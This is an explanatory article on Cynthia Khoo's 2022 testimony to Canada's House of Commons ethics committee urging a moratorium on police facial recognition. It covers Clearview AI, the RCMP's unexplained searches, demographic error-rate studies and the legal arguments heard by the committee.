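# Cynthia Khoo's 2022 testimony to Canada's Parliament on police facial recognition

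## The hearing, the witness and the law in 2022

Cynthia Khoo is a lawyer and researcher who studies how police use algorithms. On 21 March 2022 she told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that the country should halt police use of facial recognition technology (FRT), software that compares images of faces to identify someone or verify their identity. She argued that the halt should last until the technology had proved reliable, necessary and proportionate to legitimate aims, and that it might have to become a permanent ban for some uses.

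At the time, Khoo was an associate at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, in Washington, and a research fellow at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. According to *Evidence* (2022), the official transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI), she gave her own views "as an individual", drawing on her work at the Citizen Lab and that of colleagues at both institutions. That work included a 2020 report on algorithmic policing, which she wrote with Kate Robertson and Yolanda Song. The report had called for a moratorium on all algorithmic policing technologies, by which Khoo meant emerging tools that use automated computation, often to assist or supplement police decisions. She told ETHI that she had narrowed the request to one of these technologies, facial recognition, for its study.

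### How a police face search works

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is used for verification and identification. In verification, the software compares a new image with the stored image of one known person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, the subject of Khoo's testimony, it compares the image of an unknown person with every face in a database.

Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners describe the steps of a facial recognition search in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies*. An officer starts with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. The software finds the face in it, measures features such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the jaw, and encodes the measurements as a set of numbers called a faceprint. It then compares the faceprint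 with those in the database, gives each pair a similarity score, and lists as candidates all faces that score at or above a chosen threshold.

A high threshold keeps more strangers off the list (fewer false positives) but makes the software more likely to miss the right person (more false negatives). Searching a larger database also produces more false positives. At a hypothetical error rate of one wrong match in every 100,000 comparisons, a stranger trying to unlock a phone would almost never get in, because the phone makes only one comparison. A search through a million mugshots makes a million comparisons and would return about ten strangers on average, even if the person in the probe image is not in the database.

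A candidate list is a set of leads that a person has to check. Colin Stairs, chief information officer of the Toronto Police Service, described his force's procedure to the committee, which summarised his evidence in its report, *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A technician compares a still from crime-scene footage with Intellibook, the force's mugshot database, and examines the results. The force disregards results below a minimum score, and officers must corroborate an identity by other methods. The commissioners recommend a check of this kind by a trained officer who is not the investigator on the case. They also warn that reviewers can reintroduce errors and bias, partly because people tend to trust results presented as precise calculations.

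### Clearview AI and the two findings

Clearview AI, an American company, offered police a much larger database than a mugshot database, which holds photos of people police have already arrested. The company became widely known in January 2020 through a New York Times investigation (Canadian Civil Liberties Association [CCLA], 2021). Its software crawled public web pages, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, copied any image that contained a face, and turned each face into a faceprint of 512 data points. A customer who uploaded a photo got back matching images, with links to the pages they came from. By the time Canadian regulators reported on the company, it had collected more than three billion images.

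The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal privacy regulator, investigated Clearview with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The OPC's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc*, published on 2 February 2021, found that the company had broken the provinces' privacy laws and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for companies. Clearview had never asked anyone for consent, and argued that it did not need to because the images were publicly available. The regulators answered that the exception for public information does not cover photos that a company takes from social media and uses for an unrelated purpose. They also held that consent would not have made the scheme lawful, because the mass identification and surveillance of people, most of whom would never have anything to do with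 a crime, was an inappropriate purpose.

Clearview rejected all this. It likened its product to a search engine, and the harm of a face search to that of a Google search for someone's name. It also argued that Canadian regulators had no jurisdiction because its activities took place in the United States. That argument was hard to reconcile with the company's own figures, which showed 48 accounts for police and other organisations across Canada and thousands of searches. Clearview had left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation, but it would not commit to the regulators' other recommendations, which were to stop collecting images of people in Canada and to delete those it held.

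The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, was Clearview's only paying customer in Canada. Charlie Angus, a member of Parliament, complained to the OPC in January 2020 about the force's possible use of Clearview. When the OPC asked the force that month, it wrongly said it had not used the software. The RCMP acknowledged using it only after reports in February that someone had stolen Clearview's client list.

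The OPC reported its findings in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward*, a special report to Parliament dated 10 June 2021. The RCMP had bought two licences in October 2019, and its members had also opened 17 free trial accounts. The force reported 78 uses, but Clearview had logged 521 searches. The RCMP said one "use" could cover several searches for the same person, but the OPC did not accept this as an adequate explanation. It could link only about 6 per cent of the searches to the identification of child victims, which the force had described as its main purpose, and it classed about 85 per cent as unexplained. Gordon Sage, an RCMP director general, later told the committee that the unexplained searches were tests members had run on their own photos and on pictures of celebrities.

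The legal dispute was over section 4 of the Privacy Act, the law on personal information held by federal institutions. Section 4 lets an institution collect personal information only if it "relates directly to an operating program or activity of the institution". Daniel Therrien, the Privacy Commissioner, read this to mean a lawful program or activity. On that reading, the RCMP had broken the Act, because Clearview had gathered its images unlawfully and collecting them could not be part of a lawful program.

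The RCMP disagreed, arguing that section 4 contains no express duty to confirm that a supplier has obeyed the law, and that such a duty would be unreasonable for a police force with no expertise in PIPEDA. It had relied on Clearview's assurance that the images were public. The force accepted that a supplier's "apparent unlawfulness" could matter, but saw none in this case.

The Act's literal wording favours the RCMP. Therrien conceded to the committee in May 2022 that the duty is not explicit, but he argued that it has to be implicit, because otherwise a federal body could hire a company to do what the body itself may not. He asked Parliament to write the duty into the Act. The RCMP agreed to carry out his recommendations on training and on vetting new technology, but still contested the finding behind them.

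These investigations were the committee's stated reason for taking up the subject. On 13 December 2021 its members voted unanimously to study facial recognition.

### Which law covers whom

Canada had no general statute on facial recognition in 2022. The rules depended on who held the photographs and who ran the search. PIPEDA and private-sector laws in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia covered companies. The Privacy Act covered federal bodies, including the RCMP, and provincial privacy laws covered municipal police.

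Which privacy law applies depends on the police force, not on where it works. The RCMP polices eight of the ten provinces and more than 150 municipalities under contract, so a town that hires the RCMP has a police force under the federal Privacy Act, while Toronto's force comes under Ontario law. Khoo told the committee that her research had found two forces actually using facial recognition, as opposed to trying out Clearview. They were the municipal forces of Toronto and Calgary.

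Privacy statutes limit what police may do with personal information, but police also need a legal power to run the search in the first place. The commissioners list three possible sources:

- The Identification of Criminals Act lets police photograph people charged with or convicted of certain crimes. Whether it also lets them run later face searches on those photographs is unclear.
- The common law, meaning the rules that judges have built up case by case, allows police some intrusions on liberty if these are reasonably necessary to a police duty.
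- Under section 487.01 of the Criminal Code, a judge can issue a warrant for an investigative technique that no other statute covers.

Canadian courts had not yet had the chance to decide whether the common law permits police facial recognition. In January 2024 Ontario's privacy commissioner issued guidance on police obligations under the province's access and privacy laws, as ID Tech Wire reported in *Ontario privacy commissioner urges transparency safeguards for police FRT*. Biometric Update's *Ontario privacy commissioner addresses police facial recognition mugshot programs* quotes the commissioner as noting that no court or tribunal had still addressed whether searching mugshots with facial recognition is lawful.

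Like Khoo, the privacy commissioners called the existing patchwork of rules insufficient. Six weeks after she testified, they jointly asked legislators for a law defining when police may use facial recognition. The OPC announced their statement in *Privacy regulators call for legal framework limiting police use of facial recognition* (2022).

Enforcement was also uneven. On 14 December 2021, the day after the committee's vote, the OPC reported in *Clearview AI ordered to comply with recommendations to stop collecting, sharing images* (2021) that three provincial authorities had issued orders against the company. The OPC itself could investigate and make recommendations, but it could not issue binding orders or fines. A letter quoted by the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia shows that the OPC's remaining option against Clearview was to apply to the Federal Court.

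### The Charter rights at stake

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, applies to governments and every police force in the country but not to private companies. This is why Khoo worried about police who get their data from vendors.

Khoo named three Charter rights. She cited freedom of expression because people may stay away from a protest if they expect police to identify them. She also cited liberty and protection from unreasonable search and seizure, which she thought police could get around by relying on private suppliers. Her opening point was about equality, though she did not cite the Charter's equality guarantee. She said discrimination against Black and Indigenous people already exists at every stage of Canadian criminal justice, and that face searches could entrench it.

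The protection from unreasonable search has the most developed test. A court first asks whether a search took place, which depends on whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances. If a search took place, the court asks whether it was reasonable, which requires that a reasonable law authorise it and that police carry it out in a reasonable manner. In the commissioners' view, people keep some expectation of privacy in public places, even though anyone can see their faces there. They add that a court may have to assess the probe image and the database separately. For example, police may have lawfully taken a mugshot at the time of arrest but still lack the authority to search it by computer years later.

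### What the committee could do

A parliamentary committee can hear witnesses and publish recommendations, but it cannot change the law. ETHI's recommendations were only "for the consideration of the House of Commons or the Government", though the committee did request a government response. During Khoo's appearance, James Bezan, a Conservative member, suggested that the Privacy Commissioner could bring about a pause himself. Therrien later told the committee that he had no such power and that a moratorium would take legislation. Changing the federal Privacy Act would bind the RCMP but not the police in Toronto or Calgary, so the national halt Khoo wanted would need a broader measure.

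The study took in nine public meetings, 33 witnesses and eight written briefs, and the committee published its report in October 2022. Khoo's hearing was the first. She spoke before any other witness and had five minutes for her opening statement, in which she made four recommendations:

1. Launch a judicial inquiry into police use of existing mass datasets, such as mugshots, with facial recognition and other algorithmic tools.
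2. Place a national moratorium on police use of FRT until and unless it proves reliable, necessary and proportionate.
3. If police do adopt it, require public notice and comment, algorithmic impact assessments (reviews of a system's likely harms), consultation with marginalised groups, and independent oversight.
4. Hold companies that collect personal data and share it with police to public-interest standards of privacy and disclosure.

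Khoo's prepared text was slightly blunter about the moratorium than her speech. In the advance draft, which the Citizen Lab posted as *Cynthia Khoo Delivers Testimony to the Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2022), she wrote that it "may well mean a complete ban". When she spoke to the committee, she added "in some cases".

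## What arrests, accuracy tests and police records showed

Khoo began her testimony with three Black Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. She said that at the time of the crimes, Robert Williams was singing in his car, Nijeer Parks was sending money at a Western Union, and Michael Oliver was at work. ETHI's *Evidence* for 21 March 2022 records her saying that the men had endured "lost jobs, traumatized children and broken relationships". She then cited error rates from accuracy tests and described her own research findings on Canadian police forces.

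### Three arrests in the United States

Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry still from the shop's security video to his driver's licence photo. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo line-up. Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that police handcuffed him and dragged him from his home in front of his children.

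The same force arrested Oliver in 2019 over a phone snatched from a teacher. Oliver has tattoos on his arms, but the man in the video had no visible tattoos. In New Jersey, Parks spent ten days in jail in 2019 after police accused him of shoplifting at a hotel and nearly hitting an officer with a car. All three men's cases were later dismissed.

In each case the software supplied a lead that people were supposed to check. Canadian police rely on the same safeguard. Chief Superintendent Gordon Sage of the RCMP called human review "absolutely critical" in ETHI's *Evidence* for 9 May 2022, and Toronto police also require it. The American arrests show that officers can have such a check and still arrest the wrong man, but not how often this happens, because nobody told the committee how many searches American police had run.

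Khoo said only that the same "could easily happen here, if it hasn't already" in Canada. Three days later Matthew Green, a New Democrat, asked McPhail whether she knew of false positives that had caused "material harm" to innocent people. She knew of none in Canada, according to ETHI's *Evidence* for 24 March 2022, and partly credited police forces that had been "cautious and measured" in adopting the technology. The committee's final report narrowed her answer to cases that led to criminal charges. Her answer carries some weight because she too wanted a moratorium on police use.

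Still, a wrong match may never be discovered. When a member asked Colin Stairs, the Toronto force's chief information officer, whether police tell the court or the accused about a face search, he answered, "I believe it is. I'm not an expert on the procedural aspects". A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't trace an arrest back to it. If police question someone and then release them, there may be no court record. McPhail's answer therefore establishes only that no Canadian case was known in early 2022.

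Detroit's search found Williams through his driver's licence, whereas Toronto police search only their own mugshot database. Searching only mugshots would expose fewer people to a false match, but the risk would fall on people police had already arrested. McPhail warned that mugshot databases have long-known problems of bias and discrimination.

### Where the error rates came from

Khoo told the committee that facial recognition is "up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian individuals". She also said it "misidentifies more than one in three darker-skinned women" but works 99 per cent of the time for white men. She did not name her sources in the hearing, but the figures match two well-known studies.

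The first figure matches a December 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. NIST ran nearly 200 algorithms that developers had submitted on millions of photographs and measured how their errors varied between groups. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

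"Up to 100 times" fairly describes the top of NIST's range, but it is a ratio between two error rates, and both may be small. If an algorithm wrongly matches two white strangers once in a million comparisons, a hundredfold increase would make that once in 10,000 for another group. In a search through a million strangers, the first rate would produce about one false match and the second about 100.

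But NIST's results were more mixed for one-to-many searches, the kind police use. False positives were higher for African American women, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups. Khoo's sentence treated the flaw as common to all facial recognition software, when the gap between groups depends heavily on which software a police force buys.

Alex LaPlante, a senior director at Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research lab, told the committee that the best systems reach 99.9 per cent accuracy and perform consistently across groups, while in others false positive rates vary by factors of 10 or even 100. She attributed the difference to a lack of representative, high-quality data, and said that the technology tends to do well on mugshots. Stairs said that Toronto had chosen its software to minimise racial bias. He conceded that some bias remained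 in the data used to train it and, more importantly, in photography itself, which captures lighter faces better than darker ones.

The committee's report notes that in NIST's tests on American police photographs, false positive rates were highest for Indigenous people. This finding is more relevant to Canada than the figure Khoo used, and it would have supported her point about discrimination in Canadian criminal justice. NIST also found higher false positive rates for women than for men, and for children and the elderly.

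Her second figure comes from "Gender Shades", a 2018 paper by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. The products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7 per cent, and the fewest on lighter-skinned men, with error rates of up to 0.8 per cent.

In that test, the three products classified faces as male or female and did not identify anyone. An error meant that the software had labelled a woman as a man, or a man as a woman. Williams, Parks and Oliver experienced a different kind of error, in which software confused them with other people. Khoo's word "misidentifies" was therefore wrong here, and the study gives no estimate of how often a police search would pick out the wrong woman.

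The mistake persisted throughout the committee's study. According to ETHI's *Evidence* for 4 April 2022, Angelina Wang, a computer science researcher at Princeton University, explained that "Gender Shades" had "investigated gender prediction from faces". Later in the same meeting, Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, still put the 34 per cent figure to her as an error rate for identifying people. In May he told Stairs that facial recognition had error rates of up to 35 per cent in identifying Black women, and Stairs did not correct him. The committee's report then repeated Khoo's version.

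Wang drew a sounder lesson from the paper, that testers need to report results for each group separately because a high overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups.

### What happened to the error rates by 2021

Nestor Maslej, a Stanford University researcher who worked on the AI Index, told the committee that facial recognition had improved enormously. The index is an annual survey of trends in artificial intelligence that draws on NIST's tests. He said that in 2017 some of the top algorithms had error rates of roughly 20 to 50 per cent on certain sets of images, but by 2021 none had a rate above 3 per cent and the best had reached 0.1 per cent (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*).

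Maslej's AI Index figures are a strong answer to anyone who thinks that facial recognition simply doesn't work, but a weaker one to Khoo. They measure false non-matches, in which software fails to match two photographs of the same person. She complained about false positives, in which it matches two different people. The figures also covered everyone together, so they could not show whether the gap between demographic groups had closed. NIST publishes demographic results for individual algorithms, so a police force can check this for itself.

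Rob Jenkins, a psychologist at the University of York in England who studies how people recognise faces, doubted that good test scores would carry over to ordinary use. He said many of the results vendors report come from idealised conditions with reliably good images, and "we just don't know enough" about how the systems perform elsewhere. The RCMP's experience with Clearview gave his doubts some support. Sage said members who tried it found that it "wasn't always effective" and had identification problems.

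Jenkins also tried to show what a small error rate means at scale. About 100,000 passengers a day pass through Heathrow Airport, he said, so a system with 99 per cent accuracy would make 100 misidentifications a day. His arithmetic was off by a factor of ten:

- At 99 per cent accuracy the error rate is 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of 100,000 passengers is 1,000 errors a day.
- At Maslej's best rate of 0.1 per cent, the same airport would have 100 errors a day.

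Jenkins's figure of 100 errors therefore fits the best software of 2021, and his mistake made the weaker system look ten times better than it was.

Neither number measures how many wrong leads a mugshot search would produce. At a passport gate, the software compares each traveller with one photograph, which is nearly always the traveller's own. The usual error is a failure to match, which sends the traveller to an officer. A police search compares one image with a whole database, and each photograph in it is another chance for a false match. The police image may also be a poor still from a security camera, taken from above or in bad light.

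The wanted person may also be missing from the database. Suppose police run 100 searches, the culprit has a mugshot on file in 60 of them, and the software ranks the right face first all 60 times. In the other 40 searches, every face it lists belongs to the wrong person. As many as 40 of the 100 top candidates could therefore be innocent, even though the software recognised every culprit on file. A high threshold would leave some of those 40 lists empty. To estimate the number of wrong leads in Toronto, one would need to know how many searches the force ran and how often the person was on file. Stairs did not have the number of searches with him when a member asked.

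People then have to catch the software's errors, and Jenkins's research suggests that they are worse at this than most of us assume. We recognise friends easily, even in bad photographs, but we are poor at matching strangers' faces. Experienced passport staff who compared a live person with a photo document got about one decision in ten wrong. A police technician may face a harder task, because the software has chosen the candidate faces for their resemblance to the probe image. Jenkins still wanted a person in the process, because people notice some absurd errors that software makes. He recommended recruiting people with a talent for the task and training them with evidence-based methods.

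### Which forces used it, and how the public found out

For her evidence about Canada, Khoo relied on *To Surveil and Predict*, a 2020 Citizen Lab report she co-wrote. The report combined interviews, freedom-of-information requests and public documents with an analysis of human rights law. Besides facial recognition, it covered software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved, and other automated surveillance. Racial justice activists interviewed for the report called the use of these technologies "21st century state violence" done with computers instead of pen and paper. Such interviews are good evidence of how people see the technology, but not of how often it fails.

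When James Bezan asked Khoo how many Canadian police agencies used facial recognition, she said she believed several dozen had tested Clearview. Besides Toronto and Calgary, the two established users, she named three forces that were getting or planning to get other systems. The month before she testified, she had seen that Edmonton had signed a contract with NEC Corporation, a Japanese technology company. York and Peel, two regional forces near Toronto, had announced plans to get contracts.

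Damien Kurek, another Conservative member, read out a headline about Toronto police using Clearview in 84 investigations, and added that at least two of the cases had gone to court. McPhail said the Vancouver force was among those using algorithmic tools, a broader category than facial recognition. A member from British Columbia said Vancouver's police chief had assured his board in April 2021 that officers would not use facial recognition in investigations until the force had a policy.

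Khoo also said that the public knew about police facial recognition "primarily only through media, leaked documents and FOI requests". McPhail had filed many such requests herself and compared getting answers to "pulling teeth". Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of Canadian civil society organisations, said that Canada's intelligence service had refused even to confirm whether it used the technology.

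York and Peel, both on Khoo's own list, were exceptions because they had announced their plans. Toronto's police board had also held a public consultation before adopting a policy on artificial intelligence in February 2022. The policy calls for the force to post and evaluate the technologies it uses, except those it rates as low risk. But Stairs said the board had begun this work in response to Clearview, so Toronto's openness followed a controversy over a tool its officers had already used.

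### The RCMP's 521 searches

The RCMP's use of Clearview fits Khoo's description closely. The force admitted using it only after reports of the stolen client list. Its public statement of 27 February 2020 contradicted an earlier reply to the media, which Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2021) attribute to an error by the force. The Tyee's *RCMP Fails To Explain How It Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition* (2021) reported that journalists had also obtained the internal request for the software, in which the RCMP said the licences were for its child exploitation units.

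The force may have stayed silent partly out of ignorance. Sage said he believed an investigator at the National Child Exploitation Crime Centre had obtained the licences, and that the director general at the time did not know about the purchase. The force had no policy on obtaining licences, so members could get them "as they saw fit". Most of the accounts were free trials, which don't require a purchase and so may leave few records for an information request to find.

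The RCMP's figures are hard to reconcile with Clearview's log. In May 2020, the force reported 78 uses to the OPC, of which 19 were to identify victims, 14 were to look for a suspect who was evading police, and 45 were tests. Clearview's log showed 521 searches. Only 33 of these, the 6 per cent cited by the OPC, came from accounts labelled for victim identification. The log contained 443 more searches than the RCMP reported, or 85 per cent of the total, which is the share that the OPC called unexplained.

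The RCMP gave two explanations. The first was that its count combined repeated searches for the same person. The RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021) linked these searches to child victims and added that a limited number of other units had tested the software. In May 2022 Sage emphasized the second explanation, testing. He told the committee that the RCMP had used Clearview operationally in only three cases, two to identify child victims and one to find a fugitive abroad.

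Either explanation could account for some of the gap, but neither fits the records well. If most of the extra searches had been for child victims, the accounts labelled for that purpose would probably have made more than 33 of them. If all 443 had been tests, the force would have run about 488 tests, more than ten times the 45 it reported in 2020. Its early figures were partly estimates from members' memories, so an undercount is plausible. But the RCMP still had full access to its Clearview accounts when it gave the OPC those figures, and it later said it could no longer trace individual searches. Sage's account may be true, but he gave the committee no records to confirm it.

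One of the three cases shows why police wanted the tool. Sage said investigators in several countries had tried for nine or ten years to identify a victim of child sexual exploitation before the RCMP did so with Clearview. The victim was in the United States, where a court had already convicted the offender. Sage told the committee that other victims were at risk in Canada because he could no longer run such searches.

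The RCMP's account of its other tools also changed. Paul Boudreau, an acting deputy commissioner, told the committee in April 2022 that the force "is not using facial recognition technology, as it stands", according to ETHI's transcript. In May, Sage said Clearview was the only such tool the force had used, according to openparliament.ca. At the same hearing, Bezan asked him about IntelCenter, an American company that offers a database of more than 700,000 face images of people it associates with terrorism. Sage first said he was not aware of any contract. He later said the RCMP had acquired the software for an internal trial, and that its British Columbia division had stopped using it after the force learned in March 2018 that the software was not approved for operations.

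On 21 July 2022 the RCMP sent the committee a letter correcting its testimony. In it, the force disclosed that it was using two more tools with facial recognition, Spotlight and Traffic Jam. Both search open websites to help police identify victims of sexual exploitation and human trafficking, as well as missing people at risk of exploitation. The RCMP disclosed this only after members of Parliament had asked about facial recognition at two hearings. Neither tool had yet been through the programme the RCMP set up in March 2021 to vet new technology before officers used it.

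## The legal case for a moratorium and new safeguards

Khoo's legal argument for a moratorium applied even to accurate facial recognition. Better software would therefore not answer it, though it would meet many of the complaints about wrong matches. In the House of Commons ethics committee's *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2022), the transcript of her hearing, she said that facial recognition free of all bias would pose "an equal or even greater threat" to constitutional and human rights. She reasoned that an accurate system would still do serious harm, and that police should stop using it until someone showed that its benefits outweighed that harm, which nobody had yet done.

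### Why accuracy would not be enough

Khoo's first concern was the loss of anonymity. Most people on a street are strangers to everyone who sees them, and filming them does not usually reveal who they are, but facial recognition can identify them from the recording. Khoo expected this to discourage people from joining public protests. She also warned that it would make women easier to stalk.

Khoo and Kate Robertson had already explained why faces need special protection. On 22 October 2021, they wrote to the federal and Ontario privacy commissioners, who were consulting on draft guidance for police. Their letter, Citizen Lab's *Consultation on Draft Guidance for Police Services' Privacy Obligations* (2021), pointed out that people can stay off social media but cannot leave their faces at home. Police would also struggle to fingerprint a crowd in secret, but a camera can capture its faces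 from a distance.

Accuracy would not change whom police look for, either. Khoo described a satirical "white collar" crime map that covered only Manhattan's financial district. Real crime-forecasting software concentrates on break-ins and street crime, she said, so even a perfect version would catch only a particular type of person. Her example was about forecasting, but the point also applies to face searches. A flawless search of mugshots finds people whom police have arrested before, so it most affects the communities where police make the most arrests.

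Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, agreed. "More perfect surveillance means greater privacy harm and inequity," she said, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that more accurate software might be more dangerous because it would allow better-targeted discrimination.

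Some of these harms support a halt to police use better than others. A stalker is more likely to be a private person with a commercial tool than a police officer, and a police moratorium would not stop a private person. The effect on protest is plausible, but Khoo offered the committee no evidence of it. Mustafa Farooq, who heads the National Council of Canadian Muslims, said people had told his group they were worried about police taking pictures at peaceful rallies. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics transcript for 5 May 2022, the group had received no complaints about facial recognition itself. Farooq thought this was largely because people don't know when police have used it on them.

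Colin Stairs, the Toronto police's chief information officer, objected that the force's searches do not do what Khoo feared. He said it does not conduct mass surveillance or make a practice of photographing protesters. He also said the street cameras that supply its images would be recording anyway, and he likened its mugshot searches to witnesses giving testimony. This is a good answer to the concern about anonymity, because a mugshot search cannot correctly name a passer-by whom police have never arrested.

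Khoo testified more than five weeks before Stairs and did not address his comparison. She could reply that a witness can recognise only the few people she knows, while the software checks everyone in the database. She could also reply that the limit to mugshots works only if police keep to it, and Toronto officers had already gone beyond it when they used Clearview.

### Who has to prove what

Khoo put the burden of proof on the police, so critics would not have to prove harm case by case. The police would have to show that facial recognition was reliable (it identifies the right person), necessary (less intrusive methods would not be enough) and proportionate (the benefit justifies the intrusion).

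The 2021 letter cites two Supreme Court of Canada decisions that come closest to a legal basis for this. In *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), the court held that a search without a warrant is presumed unreasonable. In *R. v. Tse* (2012), it accepted that an emergency could justify intercepting private communications without a warrant, but struck down the power to do so because Parliament had provided no way to oversee police use of it and had not required notice to the people affected.

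Robertson and Khoo used these cases to argue for independent oversight, a more modest demand than a moratorium. The cases apply only to what the law counts as a search, and Canadian courts had not yet ruled on searching mugshots with facial recognition. The cases support Khoo's view of who should bear the burden, but they don't by themselves require police to stop using facial recognition.

Toronto police said they used the technology only for major crimes and major cases. The Wire Report's *Toronto Police Service, RCMP disagree with moratorium on facial recognition technology* (2022) reported Stairs saying that the force planned no moratorium of its own. He saw a balance between public safety and human rights, and thought the important thing was knowing when to use the tool.

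Restricting searches to major crimes helps with proportionality, since finding a murderer justifies more intrusion than finding a shoplifter, but it does not establish necessity. To establish that, the force would have to show that it had used facial recognition to solve cases it could not have solved otherwise. ETHI's final report records no such evidence from Stairs.

The RCMP had a stronger example in an abused child whom investigators identified with Clearview after failing for nine or ten years. The committee heard about this case only after Khoo had testified, and the moratorium she proposed had no exception for others like it. The National Council of Canadian Muslims wanted a law forbidding government use of facial recognition without a judge's approval. The same exception in a moratorium would deal with the hardest cases, though Khoo did not suggest it.

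Privacy Commissioner Daniel Therrien preferred a short list of permitted uses. He named serious crimes, missing children and identifying "people of concern" at the border, according to the House of Commons ethics committee's *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2 May 2022). The law would prohibit other uses, and even a permitted use would have to be necessary and proportionate in each case. He opposed a complete ban because he thought police had compelling uses for the technology, according to openparliament.ca.

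Therrien doubted that police should use facial recognition for common theft. In two of Khoo's examples, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over stolen watches and Michael Oliver over a snatched phone. A rule against such use would probably have prevented both searches without a general moratorium. It would do less to protect someone whom software wrongly linked to a murder, who would have far more to lose. In 2022 no Canadian law contained such a rule, which is why Khoo wanted police to wait.

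### A moratorium rather than a ban

When Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, asked Khoo to clarify her recommendation, she said a moratorium would give the country time to decide whether police should use facial recognition at all, in what circumstances and with what safeguards, and then to put those safeguards in place. She accepted that the outcome might be a ban on some uses, and pointed to American cities that had already banned the technology. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union later told the committee that at least 23 US cities had halted police or government use.

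Robertson and Khoo's letter sets two conditions for ending the halt, and both must be met. It could end only once appropriate laws are in place and the tools have proved reliable, necessary and proportionate.

Khoo did not tell the committee who would decide that police had met the conditions, what error rate would count as reliable, or how long the process might take. Therrien saw a similar weakness in laws built on broad principles. If a law requires only that police use be necessary and proportionate, he said, police have a lot of discretion to interpret it in their own interests. Khoo proposed that a judicial inquiry or national commission work out the details.

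Police would also struggle to prove that a tool is necessary if they may not use it, a problem Khoo did not address. They could, however, run it on solved cases under independent supervision or study the results of police forces abroad.

Carole Piovesan, a privacy lawyer who testified alongside Khoo, argued that facial recognition needed regulation "with a scalpel, not an axe". She mentioned hospitals that use it to monitor patients, and people who use it to make payments or unlock their phones. She recommended the European Union's draft AI law as a model because it set stricter rules for riskier uses. Khoo agreed with the scalpel approach but said Canada needed time to work out what it should involve.

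Khoo and Piovesan, both lawyers, disagreed less than the metaphor suggests. Piovesan's examples of benefits were all outside policing, so a police moratorium would not have affected them. She also supported Khoo's conditions for police contracts.

Greg Fergus, a Liberal member, asked Khoo why her proposed moratorium should not also stop companies from scraping faces. Khoo said she had limited her request to police "purely because that was the scope of my research", and that there might well be good arguments for a moratorium on use by companies and other government bodies.

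Her request was also narrower than her earlier work on algorithmic policing technologies. The 2021 letter repeats two demands from the 2020 report:

- A moratorium on police technology that processes historic mass police data, until a judicial inquiry has reviewed the practice.
- A moratorium on every algorithmic policing technology that has not met the conditions of reliability, necessity and proportionality.

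Using facial recognition to search mugshots falls under both. Khoo had narrowed her request only to fit the committee's study and had not withdrawn the broader demand.

Microsoft, which sells facial recognition, thought the committee should focus on regulating police use instead of pausing it. Owen Larter, who works on AI policy at the company, proposed a ban on indiscriminate mass surveillance, a published policy from each police force, and independent testing of the software. He also wanted police to test the software in the conditions where they use it, because a smudged lens or a badly placed camera can greatly reduce its accuracy.

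Khoo wanted many of the same rules as Microsoft, but they differed over what police should do until those rules existed. Microsoft's own conduct supports her case for a moratorium. The company refused to sell facial recognition to local police in the United States because the country had no broad privacy law, but it had no such policy for Canada. Matthew Green, a New Democrat, called this a "double standard". Larter disagreed, pointing to Canada's privacy laws. However, those laws had not kept the RCMP from using Clearview, and the force and the Privacy Commissioner still disagreed about what they required. It is hard to see why weak privacy law would justify a pause in the United States but not in Canada.

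Therrien's point that only legislation can impose a binding moratorium is a bigger problem for Khoo's argument. If Parliament has to pass a law anyway, it could pass permanent rules and skip the pause. Khoo did not address this in her testimony. The best case for a separate moratorium is that Parliament could pass it sooner. Therrien's consultation had found agreement that the law needed to change but not on what a new law should contain, and a short statute halting police facial recognition searches would not have to settle that. Parliament would still have to pass it against the wishes of the RCMP and the Toronto police.

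Therrien suggested that, in the meantime, the RCMP promise to follow the principles it had described to the committee. The force would use facial recognition only in a targeted and time-limited way, have trained experts check the results, and treat a match as a lead rather than proof of identity. Such a promise would be quick to obtain, but it would cover only the RCMP, and nobody could enforce it.

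Therrien said that a warrant requirement might mean amending the Criminal Code. Because the Code governs criminal investigations by every police force, an amendment could bind the Toronto and Calgary police as well as the RCMP.

### The inquiry into mugshots

Khoo first recommended a judicial inquiry into police reusing photographs they had taken for another purpose. Nobody consents to a mugshot, and the law lets police use force to take one. Robertson and Khoo noted in their letter that mugshot databases include people who were never charged, had their charges withdrawn, or were found innocent. Many forces destroy these images only if the person asks. Procedures vary, and some forces charge a fee.

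The letter proposes automatic destruction in defined circumstances, an end to the fees, and notice to everyone in a mugshot database. The notice would explain the legal basis for keeping the photograph and how to challenge it.

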